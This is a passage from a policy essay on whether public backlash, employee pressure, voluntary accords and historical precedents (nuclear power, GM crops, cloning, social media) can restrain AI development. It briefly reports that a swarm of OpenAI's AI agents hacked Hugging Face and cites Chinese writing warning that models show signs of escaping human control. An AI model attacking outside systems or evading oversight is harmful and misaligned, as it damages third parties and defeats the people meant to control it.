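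The evidence is mixed on whether this was a defeat for safety, as people often describe it. In March 2024 OpenAI said that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore leaves open whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to a chief executive who has the support of staff and investors. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale that would let them cash in some of their shares. The directors explained so little in public that outsiders had no clear reason to support them.

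In the same five days, employees acting together reversed a board's decision far faster than any court or legislature could have. In principle, they could use that power against a release they consider dangerous, but they would have to agree with each other and accept a loss on their own shares.

Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that by November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their companies' strongest models could ever be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some felt their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Because the sources were anonymous, it is hard to know how common these views are. But the accounts show that insiders can disagree sharply about the same models, so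 people who rely on insiders still have to decide which ones to trust.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills noted that unreleased models were responsible when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models. Customers can't boycott a model that nobody sells, and protesters may not know that it exists, so employees may be the only people able to object.

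But their objections don't always work. OpenAI's executives ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, according to New York Times reporting described by Duball. Other employees never speak up, like the workers in the study who kept quiet to protect their reputations.

### Companies that police each other

If one company can't restrain itself alone, several might agree to do it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to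 voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The White House announced no way of enforcing the agreement. The signers left open turning the steps into law later, but on the same day Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. The outside auditors could be the most useful part of the agreement, but they report to each company's directors, who may be unable to stand up to a popular chief executive.

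The companies' record on earlier pledges is uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they made from 2023 onward. The average company earned only about half the available points. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest, but the public can't rely on a promise without a way to tell whether the company kept it.

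The American chemical industry tried something similar after it faced a public backlash. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the end of the 1990s.

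King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether companies that joined the chemical industry's self-regulation program reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the federal government, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, and they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

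The evidence that the program did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that membership made companies cut faster.

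King and Lenox think membership in Responsible Care served partly to shield companies from critics and lawsuits, because a company could adopt the codes on paper, do little and still look as responsible as the other members. AI companies could similarly use a voluntary accord to calm the public without changing how they train models. Their accord does include outside auditors, which Responsible Care originally lacked, but it sets no consequence for a bad audit.

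Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited that industry's own safety institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its findings about a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer companies, and regulation had reduced competition between them. AI has few leading developers too, but they compete intensely and no comparable regulator backs their accord. The companies can't easily enforce it themselves, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. Amodei also says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

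### How outside pressure can help insiders

Executives, employees and the public can work together. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that King later concluded that successful self-regulation depends on impartial checks and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government rules. Responsible Care changed after the criticism. By 2002 its defenders could cite a new mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the same newspaper that the chemical industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

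Insiders can tell the public what to ask for, and public pressure can give executives a reason to listen to insiders. A safety researcher who warns that a delay is needed is more likely to get one if ignoring the warning could lead to a lawsuit. An executive who already wants the delay can tell investors that it protects their money. Duball reported that OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic had warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

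The events of September 2026 fit this account but don't prove it. Amodei published his call for a slowdown days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Leaders of other large AI companies backed him within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Later that month the White House held its meeting with executives to address Americans' fears about AI. Amodei had worried about these risks for years, so it is hard to say how much the resignation or the public mood affected his timing.

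Pressure helps careful insiders only if it hurts a racing company more than a careful one. Suppose local opposition to data centers takes 2 points from each developer in the example, whether it races or restrains. If its rival restrains, a developer would then get 8 points by racing and 6 by restraining. If its rival races, it would get 3 by racing and 0 by restraining. Both developers would have fewer points than before, but they would still race because racing would still give each of them more points than restraining. A lawsuit over a skipped security check is different, because a company can avoid it by doing the check.

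## The case that a backlash will fade or miss the main risks

Public pressure can help careful developers only if it lasts and punishes the conduct that makes AI dangerous. Skeptics doubt the current backlash will do both. Some want AI restrained but expect the public to go about it badly, while others would be glad if the backlash failed.

### How attention fades

Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved, according to Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs, an economist, called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and described five stages:

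1. A problem exists, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Conditions are often worse at this point than when the public finally notices.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people also become confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost. They find that it would take sacrifices as well as money, because the problem partly comes from things that benefit millions. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog but also lets people get around.
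4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them and others get bored, while a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that the government set up during the surge usually survive.

AI seems to be around the second stage, though the fit is imperfect. Americans are alarmed but not confident of a solution, and more of them trust neither party on AI than trust either one. The third stage could be difficult for the backlash, since voters haven't yet had to choose between restraining AI and keeping its benefits.

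Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting or no longer was. AI clearly meets the second condition. It meets the first less well, because some of its costs are spreading. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that AI had already helped push up the price of computer software and accessories by 15%, and that the shortage of memory chips could last through 2027. New models and accidents also keep AI in the news. Attention to AI may therefore fade more slowly than Downs's theory suggests, especially if many people lose their jobs.

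His own example, the environment, partly supports him. Sports Illustrated's *Whither the Earth* (1980) reported that by Earth Day that year, environmental groups were finding it harder to raise money and reporters were finding it harder to get their stories onto the front page. But The American Prospect's *Great Environmental Awakening* (1992) cites a 1989 poll in which 80% of respondents agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvements must continue regardless of cost. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, but the result suggests that support survived the drop in attention.

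Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested whether government activity follows a similar pattern. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization, and sorted them by subject and decade. Almost every subject had a clear peak decade. In five policy areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it.

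That average combines very different results. Changes to defense organizations rose from 13 in the 1930s to about 49 per decade after the peak in the 1940s. Changes to transportation organizations rose only from about 20 per decade to 22, and housing, which was not among the five, hardly changed. A count of organizations also can't show whether they did any good. Still, the results support Downs's point that a surge of concern can have lasting effects.

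Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern for seven of 12 subjects, and in the following decade for another four. Few people name AI in answer to that question, so by this measure public concern may not have peaked yet.

The timing of a first law therefore matters more than how long the anger lasts. If a short surge of anger creates an agency with the power to inspect developers, it could do more than ten years of resentment that produces no law.

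### Anger about other things

Even lasting anger could produce rules that miss the main risks. People who resent their power bills, fear for their jobs or dislike AI-made images may get rules on electricity prices, layoffs and copyright, while developers continue training dangerous models.

A commenter on Geoffrey Miller's 2023 essay on LessWrong strongly predicted that outrage would not lead to interventions "sufficiently drastic, correctly targeted, and globally coordinated" to slow AI enough to matter. One reason was that misuse of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) would probably trigger the outrage, while most of the danger lay elsewhere.

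Some events in 2026 fit this prediction. Garekar (2026) found in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that rising utility costs and fears about jobs were behind much of the anger over data centers. Companies have responded to those complaints. Platformer reported that they were offering to cover increases in electricity rates and had funded a $500 million effort to test wage insurance and other help for workers. These offers could help the people who complained, but they don't change how companies train or test their models.

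Legislators could also settle for an easier bill. Veronica Irwin argued in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that if Congress passed a bill on chatbots and child safety, politicians could say they had acted and leave cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the risk of extinction in partisan gridlock.

Two days after the November midterms, the journalist Casey Newton warned in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) that the movement could fail because it had "no coherent goal." He wrote that voters had given Democrats a strong mandate against data centers, billionaires' election spending and the industry's promises to replace workers. But he thought people had never agreed on what "safe" social media meant, and he saw the same problem with AI. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also worried that AI was moving too fast for Congress to spend years on fruitless hearings, as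 it had with social media. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he thought the more than 800 local groups fighting data centers rarely spoke to the parents of children harmed by chatbots or to political committees focused on AI safety.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* takes this objection further, arguing that "AI" covers so many different technologies that any policy meant to govern AI as a whole will necessarily fail. That is too strong, since legislators can define what a law covers, such as models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But the paper does identify a real gap between slogans and laws. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and legislators could learn little from that about how models should be tested.

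The best reply is that people can be angry about several things at once and can support a good bill for different reasons, as a parent and a safety researcher might with mandatory testing. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents asked their representative about self-improving AI as well as data centers. That is one meeting, but it suggests that ordinary voters can connect local complaints with the larger risks.

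A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argued that people will naturally react in different ways as more of them realize what AI could do, and that a single plan might not even be desirable when so much is uncertain. This argument is persuasive for a movement but less so for a law, because Congress has to vote on specific wording. Someone must write that wording and persuade the different groups to support it.

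Events can also draw politicians' attention to the models themselves. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* covered lawmakers' response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how, two months earlier, the government had begun reviewing advanced models through a center in the Commerce Department. Alarm about one model's abilities seems to have mattered more than public anger in that case. But public anger may make it easier for officials to act if they become alarmed for their own reasons.

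People also disagree about which risks matter most. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government is rushing to regulate the most advanced AI after failing to regulate the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, data brokers and app stores. On their view, rules that cover only the training of powerful models would also miss important problems in those markets.

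### What data center limits do to training

A limit on data centers could slow the training of dangerous models even if the people who voted for it cared only about their power bills. Developers train models on huge numbers of specialized chips, often for months, and have made them more capable partly by using more computing power. If they can't build as many data centers, they must train smaller models, take longer or find computing power somewhere else.

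Electricity is a growing part of the problem. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI development, Zhou (周, 2026) says people in the industry generally believe that power has replaced chips as the hard limit on computing. A developer with plenty of chips can still fall behind if it can't get enough electricity to run them. Zhou cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that electricity use would rise 26% in 2026 for data centers and 84% for AI servers.

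Suppose a developer uses 30 units of computing power to train models and 70 to serve customers. It plans to double both amounts and spend four months training a new model with 60 units, but voters block the expansion. If the developer keeps its old split, it has only 30 units for training, so the new model takes eight months instead of four.

The developer could instead take 30 units from its customers. Training, the most dangerous work, would then finish on time, but customers would have 40 units rather than the planned 140 and might face higher prices or slower service. How much a data center limit slows training therefore depends on what the developer chooses to give up and how much money it can afford to lose.

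The limit therefore reduces computing power for training powerful models, running hospital software and testing whether models are safe, whether the developer is careful or careless. It may also give developers that already have large data centers an advantage over newcomers. Better training methods can let a company do more with the same chips.

Newsroom America reported Newton's view that data center restrictions would mostly "buy time." The delay can still be useful if safety researchers use it to improve their methods or legislators use it to write rules about training. If nobody uses it, developers will eventually build the same models under the same conditions.

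### Moving the work elsewhere

Restrictions can also push work to places where they don't apply. Newton expected developers to respond to data center bans by moving to other states, other countries or even space. Companies already choose sites partly by the price and supply of power. Zhou reports that OpenAI paused a large project in northeast England in April 2026, when British industrial electricity cost about four times as much as American and a grid connection could take three to eight years. The Dutch company Nebius was building a center for 60,000 chips in Finland, where it could use clean power and cold air.

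Developers find it harder to move a project when opposition spreads. Texas was an obvious place to go until Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals of about 1,800 new data centers, less than a year after calling the state the epicenter of AI development (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Data Centers become the Midterms’ Political Football*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal). Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, found Republicans changing course in Michigan and Florida too. Thailand has also temporarily halted data center construction, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. A developer can probably still find a site, but it may have to pay more, wait longer or accept a less reliable power supply.

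Legislators can also write rules that are harder to escape than one county's ban on building, which applies only within that county. If a law requires tests on every powerful model sold in the United States, a company can't avoid it by training the model elsewhere. It would have to give up its American customers.

A law that covers only sales would still let a developer keep its strongest model for itself and use it to write software and do research. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such models, and one of OpenAI's took part in the Hugging Face attack. To cover these models, a law would have to regulate training and internal use, and inspectors would need access to the company. That would go much further than a dispute over a building permit, but a public that already distrusts developers might support it.

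### Competition with China

The international version of the argument is harder to answer. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the world could get the same dangerous systems from companies that American voters can't influence. This resembles the earlier example in which one of two developers faces a penalty and the other keeps racing.

Chinese companies are close enough for this to be a serious concern. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Zhou reports ranked fourth of 189 models in an independent comparison. Moonshot published the model's weights, so people with suitable computers can run it themselves. Platformer wrote that Kimi K3 was very good but that the hype might have gotten ahead of reality. Even so, customers who boycott an American developer can switch to a Chinese model.

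The best reply is that winning a race doesn't help if the winner can't control what it builds, and Chinese official writing has begun to acknowledge this danger. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qing also argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

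Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chinese concern goes beyond one essay. The Straits Times (2026) reported in September, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

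This doesn't mean that China has agreed to slow down. The Qiushi essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. A shorter piece on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends giving industry room to experiment while setting safety limits that nobody may cross. Thorbecke also reported that Beijing had dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

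But the two governments may have enough in common to negotiate. The day after meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails," though jacquesthibs found that China's short record of the meeting added little detail. American voters can't shame a company in Beijing, but they can give their president a reason to seek limits on both countries. For that to work, voters would have to care about the terms of a treaty as well as local data centers.

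### Are the critics a loud minority?

Another objection is that most of the vocal opposition comes from artists, activists and people who live near data centers, while everyone else quietly adopts AI. On this view, politicians who respond to the backlash are mistaking the views of the angriest people for those of the public.

Creative workers are a good example. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) compares a survey by the software company Adobe with a British government consultation on copyright. In the survey, 86% of 16,000 creators in eight countries said they used creative generative AI. But in the consultation, 88% of those who replied through the online portal wanted AI companies to license creative work in every case.

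Neither figure shows what most creators think of AI. People with a grievance have the most reason to answer a government consultation. Adobe sells AI tools, and its survey measured use rather than approval. Woodbridge and O'Hare point out that both figures can be true, since an illustrator may use AI to meet a deadline and still want its developer to pay for the drawings used to train it.

Representative polls are a better test because the pollster chooses the sample, so a small group can't flood it with replies. These polls don't show a contented majority. In Pew's surveys, far more people are mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited about it.

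The objection is partly right, though. Much of the dislike of AI is mild, as the NBC poll suggested, and only some people who feel it join a protest or cancel a subscription. But those who do are asking for something that many others mildly support, so they are in a much stronger position than a minority that most people oppose. The Republicans who changed their minds about data centers seem to have understood this.

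The objection also applies more to boycotts than to votes. A customer who complains about AI but keeps paying for it doesn't hurt the company financially, yet can still vote for restrictions without immediately giving anything up.

### Benefits lost to bad rules

Some skeptics worry that the backlash will succeed and do harm. People can see a worker who lost a job to software, but they can't see which patient would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. Voters may therefore blame legislators for harms they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented. Rules written in anger may also be too broad, for example by treating a program that looks for tumors like a model that can attack computer networks.

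In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong (钟, 2026) argues that the European Union's strict rules are bad for innovation, but also blames the United States for paying too little attention to safety, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. Both kinds of mistake do harm, and a government can make both at once by restricting harmless uses while leaving dangerous training unregulated.

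The burden a rule imposes depends on its design. If legislators require safety tests only for the most powerful models, most businesses and researchers can carry on as before. A general halt to data centers affects many more people. A delay to a useful product may be temporary, while a loss of control over AI might not be. Even so, some people may die waiting for a delayed treatment.

Governments can also correct bad rules, though it may take years. Peters and Hogwood argue that governments inevitably make mistakes when they do a lot in one area in a short time, and later have to reorganize what they created. The US federal government created many new organizations for commerce in the 1930s, and 76% of the changes in that area during the 1940s replaced existing organizations. Ramzanali and Lenhart are less optimistic. They compare hasty rules to shortcuts in computer code, which make each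 later addition harder, and they want Congress to set up a new expert agency instead.

The risk of bad rules is also a reason to pass good ones early. Leicht argues in *Failing the Future* that when the industry's allies block political action, every month of delay makes the eventual policies worse, and that by 2028 a populist backlash could leave supporters of AI without allies. A company that helps defeat a modest testing law this year may later face a much broader one, written by people who no longer trust it.

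## Earlier technologies that met public opposition

People who expect the backlash to bring rules for AI often appeal to history. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that cars, television and the internet all followed the same cycle, in which advocates promised wide benefits, problems accumulated, the public called for intervention and policymakers typically responded. Because a government can respond without restraining anyone, six well-known cases give a better idea of when public pressure has held back a technology that companies wanted to sell, and of what else might explain the result.

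### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their objections were narrower than the modern use of their name suggests. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes artisans whose employers used machines, run by lower-paid and less skilled workers, to drive down wages and make inferior goods. In Nottinghamshire they resented wide knitting frames, which produced cheap, shoddy stockings, and the hiring of workers who hadn't finished the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, a group that broke into a house at Bulwell in November 1811 destroyed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

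Textile workers had already tried legal means, but Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules for the woolen trades in 1809, and mass petitions failed, including one that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed the wires that made the knitting frames work and left them in churches, to be returned when employers paid fair prices. When that failed, they began smashing frames in March.

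The knitters worked in small, disguised groups and depended on their neighbors' silence. A committee of Nottingham officials and employers raised £2,000 to reward informers, but Griffin writes that popular support for the Luddites undermined the effort. Neighbors in Nottinghamshire protected the people who broke a hated technology, whereas Geoffrey Miller expects neighbors to report the people who build one.

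The Luddites' attacks led some employers to raise wages, but many soon reversed the increases, and the machines remained in use and spread. The government sent about 12,000 troops and thousands of informers, and a commission in York sentenced 17 Luddites to death in January 1813, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*.

Machines were only one cause of the movement. Binfield points out that wartime trade bans had also closed foreign markets and that food was expensive. He attributes the end of the attacks to troops and spies, but also to the lifting of those bans, cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines.

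Machine breakers elsewhere did delay new machinery. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented wide use of the spinning jenny there until the late 1780s, and after attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 most cloth makers put off new finishing machines for several years. These delays were local, though, and a region that fell behind could lose its trade altogether. Griffin notes that by 1816, competition from more mechanized Yorkshire had left the once huge cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia with almost no work.

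### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They eventually canceled more than 100, including every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about 30 years. Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radiation and waste, and they often take credit for this collapse.

Opponents of nuclear power had some early victories. In 1971 campaigners in Maryland won a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant, in which a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to take environmental reviews seriously. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Mass protest came slightly later, in the spring of 1977, when the Clamshell Alliance organized an occupation of the building site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414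 people.

Reactor orders had already collapsed before the largest protests, and before March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, so neither those protests nor the accident can have caused the initial fall. Weak demand is a better explanation. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell by more than half, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants.

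Nuclear plants were becoming more expensive to build, too. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office reported that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their builders' estimates, excluding interest. In Washington State, a consortium of public utilities started five reactors and finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, mainly because of large cost overruns and overestimated demand.

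The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate completely, because opponents could make a plant more expensive by delaying it. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest for a half-built reactor, each year of delay adds at least $200 million in interest. Lawsuits and hearings caused some delays, while design changes, new safety rules and poor management caused others. If loans had been cheap and demand had been growing fast, protests would probably have stopped far fewer plants.

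The accident at Three Mile Island mattered most for plants that were already under construction. In 1980 federal regulators began requiring emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of a reactor. State and local officials could then obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning. Suffolk County, New York, decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate Long Island, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The Shoreham plant there cost nearly $6 billion and never sold any power. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border. One of Seabrook's two reactors opened in 1990, two years after the plant's main owner went bankrupt.

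New reactor orders stopped mostly for economic reasons, while local opposition delayed or blocked particular plants that utilities still wanted to finish. Most of the reactors that had already opened kept running. Even the stigma of Three Mile Island has faded. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from the site's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019, so that the owner could afford to restart it.

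### Nuclear power in Germany

The German movement against nuclear power achieved more but took much longer. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. A court suspended construction, and the plant was never built. Activists from this and similar campaigns helped found the Green Party in 1980. In 1983 it won 5.6% of the vote, just enough for seats in the national parliament under Germany's proportional representation. With similar support, American opponents of nuclear power would probably have won no seats in Congress.

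In 1998 Germany's Greens entered government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The coalition agreed with the utilities in 2000 to limit each reactor's lifetime, and the agreement became law in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

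The Fukushima accident alone can't explain why Germany decided to close its reactors. People in Britain and France saw the same television pictures, and both countries kept their reactors. Germany already had a party, the Greens, that wanted the reactors closed, and a phase-out law that Merkel had only recently weakened. Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, also had a state election two weeks after the accident, and the Greens won the leadership of the state.

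The utilities also had less to lose than in the 1970s. They hadn't connected a new reactor since 1989, so parliament was closing aging plants rather than an expanding industry. Even so, the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

British shoppers first encountered genetically modified food in 1996 as tomato paste. Two supermarket chains sold it with a clear label, at a lower price than ordinary paste, and it sold well. Opposition grew after shoppers lost the ability to choose between modified and ordinary food. Later that year, American exporters began shipping soybeans that included Monsanto's new herbicide-resistant variety, which made farmers' work easier but had no benefit for shoppers. The exporters didn't keep the new variety separate, so food companies couldn't say which products contained it.

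In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. This made it harder to persuade the public to trust regulators about genetically modified food. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the food across Europe, concentrating on the companies that sold it rather than those that invented it.

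Targeting supermarkets was a shrewd choice because they could replace one soy ingredient with another fairly cheaply, but would lose a lot of money if worried customers shopped elsewhere. The British chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own brands in 1998. In 1999 Sainsbury's joined Carrefour of France and other European chains to find unmodified supplies, and most large British supermarkets and several food manufacturers made similar promises. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), attributes much of the campaign's success to the structure of the industry, which let activists set food retailers, who competed fiercely for customers, against the biotechnology companies further up the supply chain.

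National governments in the European Union voted on each new genetically modified crop, and they stopped approving any after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The halt became known as the de facto moratorium because the EU never formally banned new crops. It ended in May 2004, once those rules were in force. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

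Governments also played a part. Austria and Luxembourg banned a modified corn in 1997, before most retailers acted. Some economists think protecting European business was also a motive. *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (Graff and Zilberman, 2004) points out that European chemical companies sold pesticides that the American crops threatened to replace. Such interests may have made it easier for governments to refuse the crops, but they don't explain why supermarkets gave up a cheap ingredient.

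European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop, a corn found mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did. Yet Europe still imports roughly 30 million tons of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly modified, to feed its animals, and shops don't have to label meat or milk from those animals. Elsewhere, farmers planted under 2 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019. European shoppers kept the technology off their own shelves but didn't slow its spread much in the Americas.

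### Human reproductive cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. In polls, about nine in ten Americans said that cloning people would be wrong. Critics thought human cloning would endanger the child, treat people as products and confuse family relationships.

No mass movement had to organize against human cloning, because scientists, religious leaders and governments already opposed it. Dolly's creators were against cloning people. President Clinton banned federal funding for it within two weeks of the announcement of Dolly, California passed a temporary ban in 1997, and 19 European countries signed a treaty against it in January 1998. Britain made it a crime in 2001. Miller uses cloning as an example of stigma that came before a ban, and he is right about the order, since novels and films had portrayed cloned people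 as sinister for decades before anyone could create one.

The United States still has no federal law against cloning humans to produce children, although an overwhelming majority opposed it. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they stalled in the Senate because senators disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. The same disagreement at the United Nations led to a nonbinding declaration in 2005.

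Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Human cloning is the most completely restrained of the six cases, but it also has the least money at stake. The Scottish team produced one lamb from 277 reconstructed embryos. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A clinic with similar success rates would face lawsuits and perhaps murder charges, and most couples who want children can use fertility treatment or adopt. Companies openly sell cloning for livestock and pets, where it is profitable.

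The case therefore gives little evidence about whether stigma could stop something that a billion people use. It does suggest that restrictions are easier to maintain when governments impose them before an industry grows around the restricted activity.

### Social media after 2016

After the 2016 election, Americans learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Anger over privacy and propaganda later gave way to a more personal complaint that apps were harming children. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook, the company now called Meta, knew Instagram could damage teenage girls' mental health and body image. Parents whose children had died organized, and former employees testified.

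Congress held nearly 40 hearings on children and social media between 2017 and the end of January 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing Support for Child Online Safety Legislation at Senate Hearing*. At the January 2024 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar told the heads of several companies that online safety bills hadn't passed "because of the power of your companies," Axios' *Sparks fly as senators push CEOs to support online safety bills* (2024) reported. She had some evidence for this, since industry groups had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2022 on advertising against an antitrust bill that never reached the Senate floor. ABC 17 News also blamed ordinary gridlock, including Republican infighting in the House and lawmakers' reluctance to let others take the credit.

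Little had changed by 2026. In 2024 Congress ordered the sale or ban of TikTok, but Newton notes that no one bothered to enforce the law. In 2025 Congress passed a law that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. The House passed a broader children's safety bill in June 2026, but a competing Senate bill made its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own version in August, leaving the two chambers to work out their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

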